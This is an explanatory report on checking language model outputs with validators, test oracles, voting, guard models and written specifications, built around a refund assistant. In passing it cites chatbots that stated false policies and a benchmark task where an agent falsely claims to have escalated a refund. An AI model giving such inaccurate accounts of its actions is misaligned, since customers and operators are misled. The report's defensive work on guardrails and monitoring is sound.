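# Checking the outputs of language model systems: validators, test oracles, voting, guard models and the specification they need

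## What an output check does

An output check is a procedure that examines a language model system's output and accepts or rejects it before anyone relies on it. The system being checked is called the generator, and it consists of a language model and the instructions, documents and software tools its operator has given it. The checker is anything that accepts or rejects the output, such as a few lines of code, a test with a known answer, a comparison of several outputs or a second model.

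Checking outputs is an older practice than language models. Software testers have long used the term "test oracle" for the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct, and websites ran automatic classifiers on their users' posts before anyone ran them on text from a model. Toolkits for language models, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the Guardrails AI library, date from 2023, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026). *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) notes that "guardrails" is now the colloquial name for such safeguards.

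### A refund assistant and its four rules

Take a shop that runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant answers customers' questions about refunds, and it can also issue a refund through a tool: the language model writes a structured request that names an order and an amount, and the shop's payment software carries it out. The output therefore comes in two forms, sentences that a customer reads and requests that move money. The shop has four rules:

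- The assistant may refund an order only within 30 days of delivery.
- A refund may never exceed the price the customer paid.
- Whatever the assistant tells customers about refund terms must agree with the shop's published terms.
- Any refund above $200 goes to a member of staff.

The time limit, the price cap and the $200 limit concern dates and amounts in the shop's order records. The rule on published terms concerns what a sentence means, which is harder to determine, and breaking it can cost money. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website that told a grieving passenger he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for both the chatbot and the page, and awarded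 C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case shows who pays for a wrong statement but not how often language models make one.

OpenAI's guide for people who build agents (language model systems that carry out tasks with tools) gives advice similar to the $200 rule. It recommends handing decisions such as large refunds to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. But passing cases to staff makes a new kind of error possible. In one task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and one of the wrong replies is to claim that the request has gone to the finance department when it hasn't.

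### Why the output varies and can be wrong

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it chooses one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same question should in theory yield the same answer every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

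In practice, a language model running at temperature zero often gives different outputs for the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The paper traces the variation to the load on the server, which processes requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because a computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one the model chooses.

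This variation can be eliminated. Once the researchers had rewritten the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 completions were identical. The change made the software slower: in a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26. But anyone who rents a model from a provider does not control the provider's hardware or batching, and some reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) do not accept a temperature of zero, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out.

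Even perfect repeatability would not make the assistant reliable, since a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in several stages, with three attempts at each task. In one of its three groups of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred when an agent retried the same task.

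A language model draws probable tokens without comparing the sentence they form with the shop's terms or an order's delivery date. Where the model has learned well and the right document is in its instructions, probable text is usually correct, but no step in the procedure ensures that it is. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. Prices go wrong for a related reason. The shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths misquoted the prices of some basic items, and Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* explains that a language model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database.

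### Checking the output instead of changing the model

An operator who wants fewer bad answers can use safety training or prompting. Safety training adjusts the model's internal parameters, typically using human ratings of its answers, so that it produces harmful or false text less often. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the rules in the instructions. For example, the shop could paste its four rules at the top of every conversation. Both methods are worth using, but they only make bad outputs less likely in general and don't check the specific output about to reach a customer.

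*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far instructions fall short in customer service. It tested seven models as agents on 120 tasks in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, giving them policy instructions and using a second language model to play the customer. The agents reached the right business result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but only 13.8% of the runs also passed the checks on procedure, such as giving required notices and getting permissions. For instance, an agent might file a bank dispute correctly but never tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. A language model judged part of the procedure, so the 13.8% figure may be off, but the judge would have to have made many errors to explain the gap.

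An output check runs after generation and outside the model, which it leaves unchanged. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues stress in *Foundation Models as Guardrails* that an operator can therefore update or replace the check without retraining anything. If the shop extends its refund window to 45 days, it changes a number in the checker. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a simple arrangement for a family of Polish language models, in which every answer must pass a separate program between the model and the user before the user sees any of it.

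An input filter examines the customer's message before the model runs. It can stop abuse or an attempt to talk the assistant out of its rules, but it cannot help when an innocent question gets a wrong answer. Nothing in "Can I still return these headphones?" would justify blocking it, and the false statement about the refund window doesn't exist until the model writes it. OpenAI's developer documentation also separates controls on requests, controls on final outputs, controls around each use of a tool, and a pause for human approval before sensitive actions. The control around a tool matters a great deal to the shop because a refund request is an output with consequences. An action monitor is a checker that inspects each action of a running system and can stop the action before it takes effect.

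### Four kinds of checker

A validator is a fixed program that tests an output against stated rules. It takes the output and any records the rules mention, and returns pass or fail, always with the same result for the same input. Suppose the assistant requests a $95 refund on an order for which the customer paid $80. The validator looks up the order, compares the two amounts and rejects the request. Toolkits use the word more loosely, for any check a developer can plug in, and many of those checks are trained models that make mistakes, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* observes. This report groups those models with the guard models below.

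A test oracle decides whether the result for a given input is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function should return false for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, and the oracle needs a source for that rule. For the shop, a tester might write a case in which the customer asks for a refund on an order delivered 41 days ago, where the correct result is that the assistant issues no refund. The hard part is obtaining the correct answer, which testers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) notes that for a compiler or a search engine there may be no practical way to determine the correct output.

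A vote compares several outputs for the same question and selects the answer that enough of them share, or rejects them all if no answer has enough support. For example, an assistant asked five times how long a customer has to request a refund might write "30 days" four times and "60 days" once, and the vote would keep "30 days". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends sampling several times to see whether answers are consistent. A vote uses the variation between outputs as evidence, but it doesn't check them against the published terms. If the assistant writes "60 days" all five times, the wrong answer passes, and the recurring failures in *DMAIC-Bench* suggest that such cases are not rare.

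A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs, outputs or actions under a policy, a set of written rules on what an output may contain or do. It reads the text, usually with the conversation around it, and returns a label. Llama Guard 3, a guard model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, labels a text safe or unsafe and lists the categories it violates, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). With the shop's terms as its policy, a guard model could reject the reply "Don't worry, we always make exceptions after the deadline", which contains no number for a validator to compare. Keyword lists and other simple filters are fast but often fail on context and paraphrase, which is why developers turned to language models for the job, according to Nguyen and colleagues. However, a guard model is also a trained model and makes errors of its own.

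Products combine these kinds of check. Slack, the workplace messaging service, lists content filters, validation of the output's format, and safety instructions in the prompt among the protections for its AI features. It says these protections add to the safety measures inside the models.

### Misses and false alarms

A checker can go wrong in two ways. A miss is an unacceptable output that the checker passes, such as a $150 refund on an order delivered 45 days ago. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the checker rejects, such as a refund of the $40 a customer paid, requested on day 12. The more familiar terms "false negative" and "false positive" are ambiguous here. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) defines a false negative in software testing as a failed test that the oracle reports as passed, which is a miss. Where "positive" means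 that an answer is correct, the same error is called a false positive.

Either error is easy to eliminate on its own. Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 outputs in a day and 50 of them break a rule. A checker that blocks everything has no misses, but it has 950 false alarms and leaves the shop with no usable outputs. If the checker instead passes everything, there are no false alarms, but all 50 bad outputs get out, just as they would without a checker. So a claim that a checker "catches every violation" means little without knowing how many good outputs it also blocks.

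Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. Being both is harder, and they prove that for some policies no program can be exact if the generator can produce every possible text. If a guard isn't exact, someone has to decide whether to tolerate more forbidden outputs getting through or more permitted ones being blocked. Slack leaves part of that decision to its customers' administrators, who can set the content filters to maximum, default or none. It gives blocked legitimate requests as one reason to change the setting.

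Both errors also depend on a specification, an explicit, inspectable description of which outputs are acceptable. A checker that looked only at the business result would have accepted 69.3% of the runs that Yu and colleagues collected. It would have made no mistakes under a specification that covered only results. If the specification also included the required procedure, 80.1% of the accepted runs would be misses, even with the same checker and the same outputs.

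## Writing down what an acceptable output is

A checker can be no better than the specification it applies, because its misses and false alarms both depend on that specification. The argument that every checker applies a specification is short, but a sceptic could challenge it at several points.

### Why every checker has a standard

A checker helps the people who run a system only to the extent that it accepts the outputs they would be happy to release and rejects the rest.

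An output alone doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Suppose a support assistant requests a refund 38 days after delivery. The request is acceptable in a shop with a 45-day refund window but not in one with a 30-day window, even though its text is identical in both. A checker that is given only the request must return the same verdict for both shops, so it is wrong in one of them. To be right in both, it needs information that differs between them, such as the length of the refund window. The number of ways to divide outputs into accepted and rejected doubles with each additional output, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to divide just 20.

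A useful checker therefore applies some standard. A standard written down where others can inspect it is a specification. Otherwise, it is implicit in a programmer's assumptions, a set of labelled examples or a model's parameters. This means only that a standard exists, not that anyone has to write it down or that it has to be complete.

### Where the standard comes from

A programmer who remembers only that leap years are divisible by 4 will write a version of isLeapYear, the function from the previous section, that returns true for 1900. That year is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. Both true and false are well-formed answers, so the error can't be detected from the output alone.

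Mughal and Bilal define a verdict's source of authority as whatever one would point to in defending the verdict. They distinguish seven sources and sort 83 studies of test oracles that use language models by the main source each study relied on.

| Source of authority | What one would point to | What happens when the faulty function returns true for 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | A written description of the intended behaviour | The documentation gives the rule for century years, so the oracle rejects the answer | 35 |
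| Implementation-derived | The current code or its existing tests | The code returns true, so true becomes the expected answer | 17 |
| Model-parametric | What a language model learned in training | The model probably rejects the answer, but there is no document to cite | 17 |
| Human-elicited | Criteria a person supplies for this judgement | The outcome depends on whether the tester remembers the rule | 7 |
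| Reference-differential | A separate implementation | A calendar library returns false, and the disagreement exposes the fault | 5 |
| Regression-from-prior-version | An earlier version of the program | The last release returned false, so the change looks suspicious | 2 |
| Implicit-intrinsic | General signs of health, such as not crashing | The function ran and returned a valid value, so the answer passes | 0 |

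In 42 of the 83 studies, just over half, the oracle reached its verdict without any external specification. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their search missed about four eligible studies, and if all four used specifications, the 42 would become a minority. They also left out studies that test language models themselves, so the proportions may be different for support assistants. The 42 oracles are still consistent with the argument, because each has a standard, drawn from code, a person, another program or a model's training, even though nobody had to supply a written description of correct behaviour.

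The review separates the source of a verdict from its mechanism, which is how the oracle computes pass or fail. Mechanisms include running an assertion (a condition in code that the result must meet) and "LLM-as-a-judge", which means asking a language model to grade an output. Of the 22 studies that used a model as a judge, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification and three on criteria from a person. If two shops both say that "an AI reviews every reply" but only one has given the reviewing model its refund terms, only that shop can show a customer which term a blocked reply broke.

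Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of a verdict limits how far we should trust it. By trust they mean how well someone could defend the verdict. They say their ranking of sources is conceptual, and they did not measure whether oracles with specifications make fewer errors. They also accept that a defective specification can be worse than a well-tested reference program.

### Four objections

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, give the example of solving x³ − x = 0. Finding a solution takes some algebra, but checking one only takes substitution. Substituting 1 gives 0, so 1 is a solution, while substituting 2 gives 6, so 2 is not. They call a description of what a task should accomplish a statement specification, and a description of how to verify the result a solution specification. The equation serves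 as both, but for a radio the statement specification is the circuit diagram and the solution specification is the voltages and currents to expect at various points.

A proposed solution to an equation is easy to check by substitution because the equation is an exact specification. Even that specification can be incomplete. If the solutions are −1, 0 and 1, the answer "x = 1" passes, but a user who wanted all the solutions needs a further check. The checker also needs access to the specification. The answer "You have 60 days to ask for a refund" takes seconds to check, but only for someone who has the shop's terms.

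Crash tests and consistency tests work on programs that nobody has documented, because they rely on standards so widely shared that hardly anyone writes them down. A tester can see that a program has crashed, or that it gave two different answers to the same question, without knowing what the program is for. But these standards miss some faults. The faulty leap-year function doesn't crash, and it returns the same answer for 1900 every time. It also satisfies the assertion that every year it reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. A crash test can also raise a false alarm: if someone enters "banana" as the year, the function may be right to stop with an error. Weak standards seem to be a common problem. In the review, 38 of the 83 studies reported oracles too loose to detect faults and 11 reported oracles that were too strict, though how often researchers report a problem may not match how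 often it occurs.

People can often label things they cannot define, so a classifier can learn from their examples without anyone stating a rule. But the labels are only a partial specification, and the training procedure fills in the rest. More data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose someone correctly labels every year from 1901 to 2099 as a leap year or not. All 199 labels fit the rule "divisible by 4", because the only century year among them is 2000, which was a leap year. A classifier trained on those labels could match every one of them and still wrongly classify 1900 as a leap year.

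Labels also depend on when the labellers made them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea in both. The researchers' two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (perfect agreement would be 1). Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The team had tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. Those ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared after the team corrected for the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea.

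The last objection is that a capable model can already recognize a good answer. This is fair for leap years, since the calendar rule appears throughout the text that models are trained on. Relying on the model's training also makes sense when there is nothing else to consult, as with the look of a mobile app. But a model cannot have learned terms that the shop changed last week, and its general standard for a good answer may differ from that of the people using it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4.1 scoring simulated casualties from 1 to 4 by severity. It gave a 4 both to a girl who had no pulse and wasn't breathing and to a child who had a pulse and was making eye contact. Clinicians had scored the second child 2. The scores alone don't show which symptoms led to them, so a clinician who disagrees has no rule to correct.

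A written criterion helps only if the judge model applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria. It kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from Llama. These rates may understate how closely the judge followed the criteria, because the small language model that wrote the reversed criteria may have made mistakes, and some answers might fail both versions. For example, an answer that mentions no dose neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives the wrong dose". Still, such cases would have to be very common to explain most of the unchanged verdicts, so the judge was probably often applying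 a standard of its own.

### What a correct checker can still get wrong

Even a checker that applies its specification perfectly can let through outputs that nobody wanted. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a formula that shows how. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, state it as two conditions:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

R is the requirement, or what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, W is the assumptions about the world, and P is the program. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "guarantees". The first condition is that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement. The second is that the program satisfies the specification. When a checker inspects outputs one at a time, the second condition becomes "every released output satisfies S".

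Suppose the shop wants to refund only customers who ask within 30 days of receiving their goods. Its specification compares the request date with the delivery date in the order record, on the assumption that the parcel arrived on the recorded date. If the courier marks parcels as delivered when they leave the depot, a customer whose parcel then takes a week to arrive loses a week of the refund period. The checker follows its specification correctly, but some customers don't get the refunds the shop promised.

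Sion and April describe four gaps between intention and result. The conformance gap is between the program and its specification, and checking can close it. The evaluation gap arises when the tests a builder can see are weaker than the specification, and the remedy is to hide some tests from the builder. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap is between the specification's assumptions and the real world. Comparing outputs with the specification can't close either of these last two, because the specification or its assumptions are wrong. People have to find the requirement gap by reviewing the specification, and the model gap shows up in what happens after release.

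The 2024 Air Canada case is a good example of the requirement gap. A typical content filter looks for things like threats, obscenity and hate speech. The chatbot's statement about reduced fares contained none of these, so a content filter would have passed it, correctly by its own specification. The statement contradicted the airline's terms, but a filter without those terms could not have detected this. Stoica and colleagues list the case among failures that better specifications might prevent, and recommend specifying the policies that answers should be checked against. For a Chevrolet chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1, they similarly suggest writing down what counts as a valid offer, such as a minimum price, and checking each offer against it.

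### Turning requirements into rules

The first step is to collect requirements from published terms, the law, staff manuals and records of past complaints. The choice of checking tool should come after this, because a shop that began with an off-the-shelf content filter could easily end up with detailed rules about obscenity and none about refunds. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides a documentation template in which people who use language models as judges record the concept they care about, the criteria that stand for it and the limits of those criteria, independently of the tool.

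It also helps to decide separately what matters, how to measure it, and what level is good enough. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who build products on language models, separates these three decisions. For the shop, what matters might be that replies agree with the published terms. The measure might be the share of sampled replies in which a member of staff finds a contradiction, and the acceptable level might be one in 1,000. If an evaluation seems useless, any of these decisions could be at fault, and a better measure won't help a team that hasn't agreed on what matters.

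Next, each requirement has to become a falsifiable statement, one that some possible output would clearly violate. "No refund exceeds the price the customer paid" is falsifiable because a $95 refund on an $80 order violates it. "Be fair about refunds" is too vague, since two sensible people could disagree about whether almost any reply meets it. One requirement may need several such statements. Sion and April derive four guarantees from the requirement that users can read only the documents they own. Two of these are that the system rejects an expired login token and that it never returns a deleted document. A team can work out later whether a fixed program can decide each statement exactly or a guard model has to apply it as a policy.

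Every statement of what is acceptable also needs examples of outputs to accept, outputs to reject and borderline cases. The borderline cases are usually the most informative. In a leap-year task, for example, a single label for 1900 rules out the shortcut "divisible by 4", which can agree with 199 easier labels. The expected verdicts should come from the requirement, not from the system's current behaviour, or they will repeat its faults.

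Writing borderline examples tends to raise questions that the requirement doesn't answer. These belong in the document as open questions, because otherwise whoever builds the checker will answer them by accident. This happened in an experiment by Sion and April, in which language models wrote tests from the specifications of three small services. One specification did not say whether passwords could contain characters that a computer cannot encode. Some of the models' tests required the service to accept them, and in two runs those tests blocked a correct program. Models can also help find such gaps. When they worked from the specification without seeing the code, they listed at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. But none of the models produced the open question that Sion and April use to illustrate their own method, which is whether an administrator may read everybody's documents.

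Requirements can also contradict each other, so the document should name a person to decide between them rather than leave the choice to the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, gave language models two incompatible descriptions of the same mathematical task and recorded which one each answer followed. Across 550 conflicts, among answers that matched either description, 87% followed formal notation over plain English, and 78% followed plain English over worked examples. The second result varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples over the plain English 56% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 3% of the time.

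These models were solving problems rather than checking outputs, so the percentages may not apply to guard models. But the shop could still have a problem if its policy sets a 30-day limit and a worked example in the same document approves a refund on day 32. Replacing one guard model with another could then change which customers get refunds, even though nobody had changed the policy.

### Criteria change as people read outputs

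*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people can only partly say what they want before they see what the system produces. The procedure so far assumes that they can say it fully. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs and writes candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to another model. The user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

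Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes with the tool. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people, organisations or other named things from each of 100 tweets and describe them, without extracting any hashtags. The participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some added criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not anticipated, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

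Two participants also interpreted the hashtag rule differently. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one thought the model should leave out "Nike" altogether, while the other accepted "Nike" without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, which matched only the second participant's grades. Five of the nine participants showed each kind of drift.

The study by Shankar and colleagues is good evidence that people who write criteria without reading outputs will leave some out. It is weaker evidence for their stronger conclusion, that no one can settle criteria completely before people judge outputs. They suspect that more time would not help, because the criteria depended on the outputs the participants happened to see. But nine people working for less than an hour on one unfamiliar task cannot establish that much. The participants also had no customers or manager to answer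 to and no published terms to follow, whereas a shop with a written refund policy has much firmer criteria from the start.

Later work supports the weaker claim. For *Who's Keeping Score?*, which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, Chopra and colleagues watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for tasks such as grading essays and screening job applicants. The participants again discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The team then built Attune, which compares records in pairs, derives criteria and scoring rules from the comparisons, and lets the user edit both. Users therefore start from a draft based on the data, which may suit people who find it hard to write criteria from scratch.

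Other studies suggest that reading outputs isn't always enough either. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a model's answers during their normal work and again about two days later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or trying the recipe the model had given them. For the shop, this means checking which refunds led to complaints as well as reading the replies. The researchers in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored inconsistently, but the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable between rounds. This is encouraging for anyone writing a specification, because people's priorities may be more stable than their individual verdicts.

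However, not every change of mind is an improvement. We can't tell from the grades whether the two participants who moved from "all proper nouns" to "most" realised that their first rule was too strict or got used to the model's mistakes. A shop's developer who reads 50 replies promising refunds on day 33 might start to find them reasonable, but the published limit is still 30 days. Reading outputs is a good way to find missing rules and ambiguous words, but the person named in the document should decide whether to relax a rule.

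A revision also needs testing on the output that prompted it. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating grading criteria with language models, gives a reviewing model the results for one answer under both the old and the new criteria. It instructs the model to approve the change only if the new criteria fail the answer because of the confirmed defect, and to reject changes that would exclude valid answers. The shop can do the same by running each new version of a rule on its whole file of examples.

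### One refund rule in full

One sentence in the shop's terms allows customers a refund within 30 days of delivery. The table below shows what that sentence might become after the work described above.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A customer may have a refund within 30 days of delivery. |
| Source of authority | The shop's published refund terms, in the version that applied when the customer placed the order. |
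| Statement | The assistant may request a refund only if the customer first asked for it no more than 30 calendar days after the delivery date in the order record. The day of delivery is day 0, and all dates are in the shop's time zone. |
| Assumption | The delivery date in the record is the day the parcel reached the customer. |
| Accept | Delivered 1 March, customer asks on 13 March (day 12). |
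| Reject | Delivered 1 March, customer asks on 11 April (day 41). |
| Borderline, accept | Delivered 1 March, customer asks at 23:50 on 31 March (day 30), and the assistant sends the request at 00:05 on 1 April. The customer's message sets the date. |
| Borderline, reject | The order record has no delivery date. The checker blocks the request and passes the case to staff. |
| Open question | An order arrives in two parcels, on 1 and 9 March, and the customer asks for a full refund on 5 April. That is day 35 for one parcel and day 27 for the other. Staff handle these cases until there is a decision. |
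| Who decides | The head of customer service. |
| Added after reading outputs | On day 41 the assistant refused a refund but offered store credit for the full price. The terms don't mention store credit. The assistant may not offer it until the head of customer service decides. |

The statement is much longer than the original sentence because "within 30 days of delivery" left open which event must meet the deadline, whether the day of delivery counts, and which time zone's midnight applies. A programmer with only the original sentence would still have had to choose an answer to each, probably without telling anyone. The last row could hardly have come from the terms alone, since nobody had thought about store credit until the assistant offered it.

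## Rule-based validators and what a rule can decide

A rule as precise as the one in the table above can go into a validator, a fixed program that always gives the same result for the same inputs. Validators usually work in layers, where the early layers need only the output and the rules, and the last also needs the shop's records.

### One refund call through four layers

Suppose a customer paid $48 for headphones and asks for her money back 12 days after delivery. The assistant should refund $48. Instead it sends the payment software this request:

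```
{
  "order_id": "A-10472",
  "items": [{"sku": "HP-20", "refund": 480.00}],
  "total": 480.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "reason": "changed_mind"
}
```

The request is in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. The model has added a zero to the amount.

The syntax layer checks whether the text parses as JSON. It accepts this request, but would reject one that had a missing bracket or began with "Sure, here is the refund".

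The schema layer checks the fields. JSON Schema is a widely used language for describing what a piece of JSON must contain. The shop's schema might require an order number that matches a pattern (a letter, a hyphen and five digits), amounts that are numbers above zero, and a reason from a fixed list. It would reject an amount written as "forty-eight dollars", but 480 is a number above zero, so the request passes again.

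Rules can also check fields against each other. JSON Schema can make one field depend on another, for example by requiring a photo whenever the reason is "faulty". It can't add up a list, so programmers write rules like "the total equals the sum of the item refunds" in ordinary code. That rule would catch a total of 480 beside an item refund of 48. Here the request still passes, because the model wrote the same wrong figure in both places.

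The validator catches the mistake by looking up order A-10472 in trusted records. It finds that the customer paid $48 and rejects the request. Checking the text of the request alone could not have revealed the error, because the same text would be correct for a $480 order.

The shop's rule of sending refunds above $200 to a member of staff would also have delayed the payment. But it would have delayed a correct refund of $480 too, and the employee would still have had to notice the extra zero. On an $18 order, the same mistake produces a refund of $180, which is under the limit, so the rule would miss it.

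A validator that checks a refund against the order record should take the price paid from that record. If it took the price from a field in the model's request, it would only be comparing two of the model's own figures. The customer's identity should likewise come from the website's login, or a customer could talk the assistant into refunding somebody else's order. The validator also needs to count earlier refunds on the order, because two refunds of $48 would each pass a check against the price but together come to $96.

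The shop could also prevent this error by having the model's request name only the order and the items, and having the payment software calculate the amount. The model would then never supply an amount, though it could still pick the wrong item.

### Restricting the next token

A validator rejects a malformed request after the model has written it, while constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. Constrained decoding uses a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed. Software can derive a grammar from a JSON schema.

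Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop. The software updates its place in the grammar with the latest token and works out which tokens the grammar allows next. It takes the model's probabilities for all tokens, sets those of the disallowed tokens to zero, and draws the next token from what is left. The loop ends when it draws the token that marks the end of the text. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, express the rule as a formula:

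p_GCD(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, G) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · 1[xₜ valid under G]

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far, G is the grammar, and p is the model's own probability. The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means the software rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has reached the amount in the refund request. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, which would begin an amount in words, 0.3 to "48" and 0.2 to "480". The schema requires a number, so the software rules out the quotation mark and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The amount is now certain to be a number, but rescaling has doubled the probability of the wrong number, and the schema can't prevent this because it restricts only the form of the amount.

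A subtler flaw is that the method looks only one token ahead. Suppose the schema allows two reasons, "wrong_size" and "faulty", and a customer has received headphones in the wrong colour. The model starts with "wrong" with probability 0.9 and "faulty" with probability 0.1. After "wrong", it would continue with "_colour" with probability 0.99 and "_size" with probability 0.01. But "_colour" isn't allowed, so the software forces "_size", and 90% of requests end up with the reason "wrong_size". The model's own probabilities for the complete reasons are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "wrong_size" and 0.1 for "faulty". If the software chose between them in that proportion, "wrong_size" would come up only about 8% of the time.

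Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from these corrected probabilities is intractable, so researchers have developed approximations. In this example, adding "other" to the list of permitted reasons would help the shop, but a better sampler wouldn't help much, since both reasons currently on the list are false.

### What the engines enforce

Developers rarely write this software themselves. They use an open-source engine or one that a model provider runs. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) acknowledged that the company's earlier "JSON mode" ensured valid JSON but not that the output would match a particular schema, and announced a replacement that takes the developer's schema.

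Geng and colleagues tested six engines on thousands of real schemas, most from public code repositories. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output then satisfied it. The table gives the share covered in three of their collections.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub schemas with 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 65% | 13% |
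| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

Function calls are the closest match to a refund request, and every engine handled most of them. Coverage fell steeply on larger schemas. OpenAI and Gemini scored low mostly because they rejected schemas. When OpenAI's engine accepted a schema in these three collections, the output complied at least 97% of the time.

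These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have probably improved since. The project that maintains Guidance also hosts the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about Guidance's first place. Guidance is fast because it fills in text without running the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation. On function calls, it took 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for the model alone and about 30 with Llamacpp or Outlines.

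An engine can also accept a schema and enforce it wrongly. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. An engine that refuses a schema is the lesser problem for the shop, because the developer finds out immediately.

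Providers' documentation lists similar gaps. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its constrained decoding doesn't support minimum and maximum values or most limits on length. Anthropic's helper software removes these limits from the schema and adds them to the field's description, so a rule like "total is at most 200" is only a suggestion while the model is writing. Some versions of the software then check the finished response against the original schema. Anthropic's decoding engine may change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list. Databricks' *Structured outputs* also warns that its service doesn't enforce length or size limits on objects and arrays. dottxt, which sells a competing product, reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignores schema properties it doesn't support.

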